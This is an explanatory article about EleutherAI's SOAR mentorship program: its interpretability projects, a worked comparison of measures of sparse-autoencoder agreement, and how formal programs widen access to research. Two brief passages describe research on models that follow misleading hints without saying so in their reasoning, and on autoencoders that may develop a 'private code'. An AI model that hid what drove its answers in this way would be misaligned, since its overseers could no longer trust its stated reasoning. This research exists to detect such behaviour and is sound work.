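PyTorch is the usual software library for building neural networks. These requirements rule out people who have never programmed, but not experienced programmers who have never done research. Five of the nine projects have room for three or more people. The most accessible is the one on right answers for wrong reasons, which takes up to ten people for six hours a week. Participants write each reasoning problem in three versions: a clean one, one with a subtle hint, and one with a misleading hint. If a model follows the misleading hint but never mentions it in its written reasoning, that reasoning doesn't fully explain how it got the answer. Participants then look for sparse autoencoder features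 that are active when the model takes such shortcuts. Writing and labeling the problems requires care more than technical experience, so a beginner could be useful from the first week.

Two of Paulo's projects start from other people's recent findings. In the one on activation verbalizers, participants run Anthropic's natural language autoencoders on Google's Gemma. These autoencoders describe a hidden state in ordinary words and then try to rebuild it from the description. Participants test what happens when they paraphrase the description. If the meaning carries the information, a paraphrase should work about as well as the original. A much worse reconstruction would mean that the exact wording matters, perhaps because the system has developed a private code.

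The other project is about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's preference for an animal by training on numbers the other model generated. Participants use the PolyPythias models to test whether the effect depends on the order of the models' training data.

The 16 projects advertised between 26 and 71 places in total, with at most 35 for interpretability. Even 71 is half the number of people EleutherAI accepted in 2025. These limits may not have been strict. AstroBridge, a project to connect astronomical data to language models, advertised one or two places, but its paper has 14 authors, only five of whom were its listed mentors.

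Mentors are probably the program's main constraint. Paulo, working alone, could take at most six people across his three EleutherAI projects, and most of the other mentors came from outside. A mentored program also has to offer subjects its mentors know, unlike an open server, which can attract volunteers for any subject. Several of the outside mentors worked with UniverseTBD, an astronomy group that EleutherAI supports, which helps explain why four of the 16 projects involved astronomical data.

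### Repeating the seed study

In the seed-stability project, one or two newcomers set out to replicate Paulo and Belrose's finding that two sparse autoencoders with different starting weights share well under half their features. Another study had later got different results, and the newcomers were to find out why. They would train several autoencoders on Pythia 160M, repeat the original comparison, and then try other ways of measuring agreement.

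The choice of measure could explain a lot. Paulo and Belrose had required a cosine of at least 0.7 between two features' directions. One alternative is activation overlap, which compares the tokens on which features are active. In a simple version,

$$\mathrm{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of tokens on which each feature is active. Suppose each is active on 1,000 tokens and they have 900 in common. The overlap is then $900/1{,}100$, or about 0.82, which most people would call the same feature. But if the cosine between their directions is 0.6, the original method counts them as different.

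Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is more forgiving. It compares two autoencoders as wholes, without pairing up their features. Let $X$ be a table with one row per token and one column per feature of the first autoencoder, holding the amount of each feature, and let $Y$ be the same for the second. After subtracting each column's average,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert_F},$$

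where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two autoencoders agree completely about which tokens are similar to one another, up to an overall scale.

That can happen even if they have no features in common. Take three features whose directions are at right angles, and replace them with

$$\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

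These are also at right angles, so they carry the same information, and CKA is exactly 1. But the cosine between a new direction and an old one is never more than $\tfrac23$, so the original method finds no shared features. (The result would be less neat with a real autoencoder, which sets negative amounts to zero.) SVCCA, the third alternative, looks for combinations of features that correlate well across the two autoencoders, so it can also miss differences between individual features. Two studies could therefore report very different amounts of agreement even if both were done correctly.

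This was a sensible project for a newcomer because it had a clear first step, a small public model, and a mentor who had written the original paper. Five weeks at 15 hours a week gives each person at least 75 hours, which should be enough to repeat the main comparison.

No result has appeared on EleutherAI's list of SOAR papers. Paulo had planned only a blog post, so this doesn't mean the project failed, but the disagreement between the two studies still has no public explanation. The list has three workshop papers from 2026. One is about prompts that steer a model's behavior before fine-tuning, and another came from AstroBridge. The third, *Do Astronomical Foundation Models Know When They Will Fail?*, probably came from the project on uncertainty across astronomical surveys, which EleutherAI listed under interpretability.

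### Does an application form let more people in?

The SOAR program evidently reached people whom the Discord server's open channels did not. It drew over 500 applications in two weeks, more than twice the server's current number of monthly active members, and turned away more than 350 people in 2025. Anyone can read the server, but Gunness had noticed that newcomers would rather apply to something formal, such as a fellowship, than start helping with someone's code. Applying also lets somebody else judge their level, so they don't have to do it themselves. Those accepted have a mentor and a list of tasks, and no longer need to interrupt a channel full of strangers to ask what they could do.

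Anyone can apply, but EleutherAI chooses people by their "ability to contribute to a project", so a self-taught programmer has a fair chance and a complete beginner has very little. The longest projects require up to 30 hours a week, which few people with a full-time job can manage. An open channel has no deadline or minimum hours, so Hallahan could read for months before doing anything useful, without anyone having to predict from a form that he would.

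Linåker and colleagues studied 14 open language-model projects, including EleutherAI. They reported that EleutherAI lets members run their own projects in Discord channels, but its core team makes the final decisions about GPT-NeoX and the Evaluation Harness, a program for testing language models, because so many people depend on them. Anyone may contribute code to GPT-NeoX, but that had not been enough to bring in beginners. An EleutherAI developer said that few outsiders contribute, because it takes so much expertise, and that those who do mostly use GPT-NeoX professionally.

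Other projects in the study attracted far more people by giving them work that needed a different kind of knowledge. Over 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere's non-profit arm. Speakers of neglected languages, who knew something the researchers did not, were especially keen. SpeakLeash's community gave more than 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic text. Masakhane, the African-language group, treats language skills as a contribution in themselves and teaches its volunteers programming, experimental design and academic writing. Several volunteers have gone on to graduate study abroad.

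Linåker and colleagues interviewed developers of well-known projects but not the volunteers who joined or gave up, so they can't say how many beginners each approach lost. Interpretability also has less work that requires only everyday knowledge. Riggs's two-minute checks of individual features were such work, and so is labeling answers for the project on right answers reached for wrong reasons.

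SOAR has probably widened access for people who can program but don't know how research works, since those who don't get in can still use the open channels. It does much less for the people EleutherAI asks to observe. A student who can't yet write Python has little chance of a place and has to learn it elsewhere before applying the following summer.
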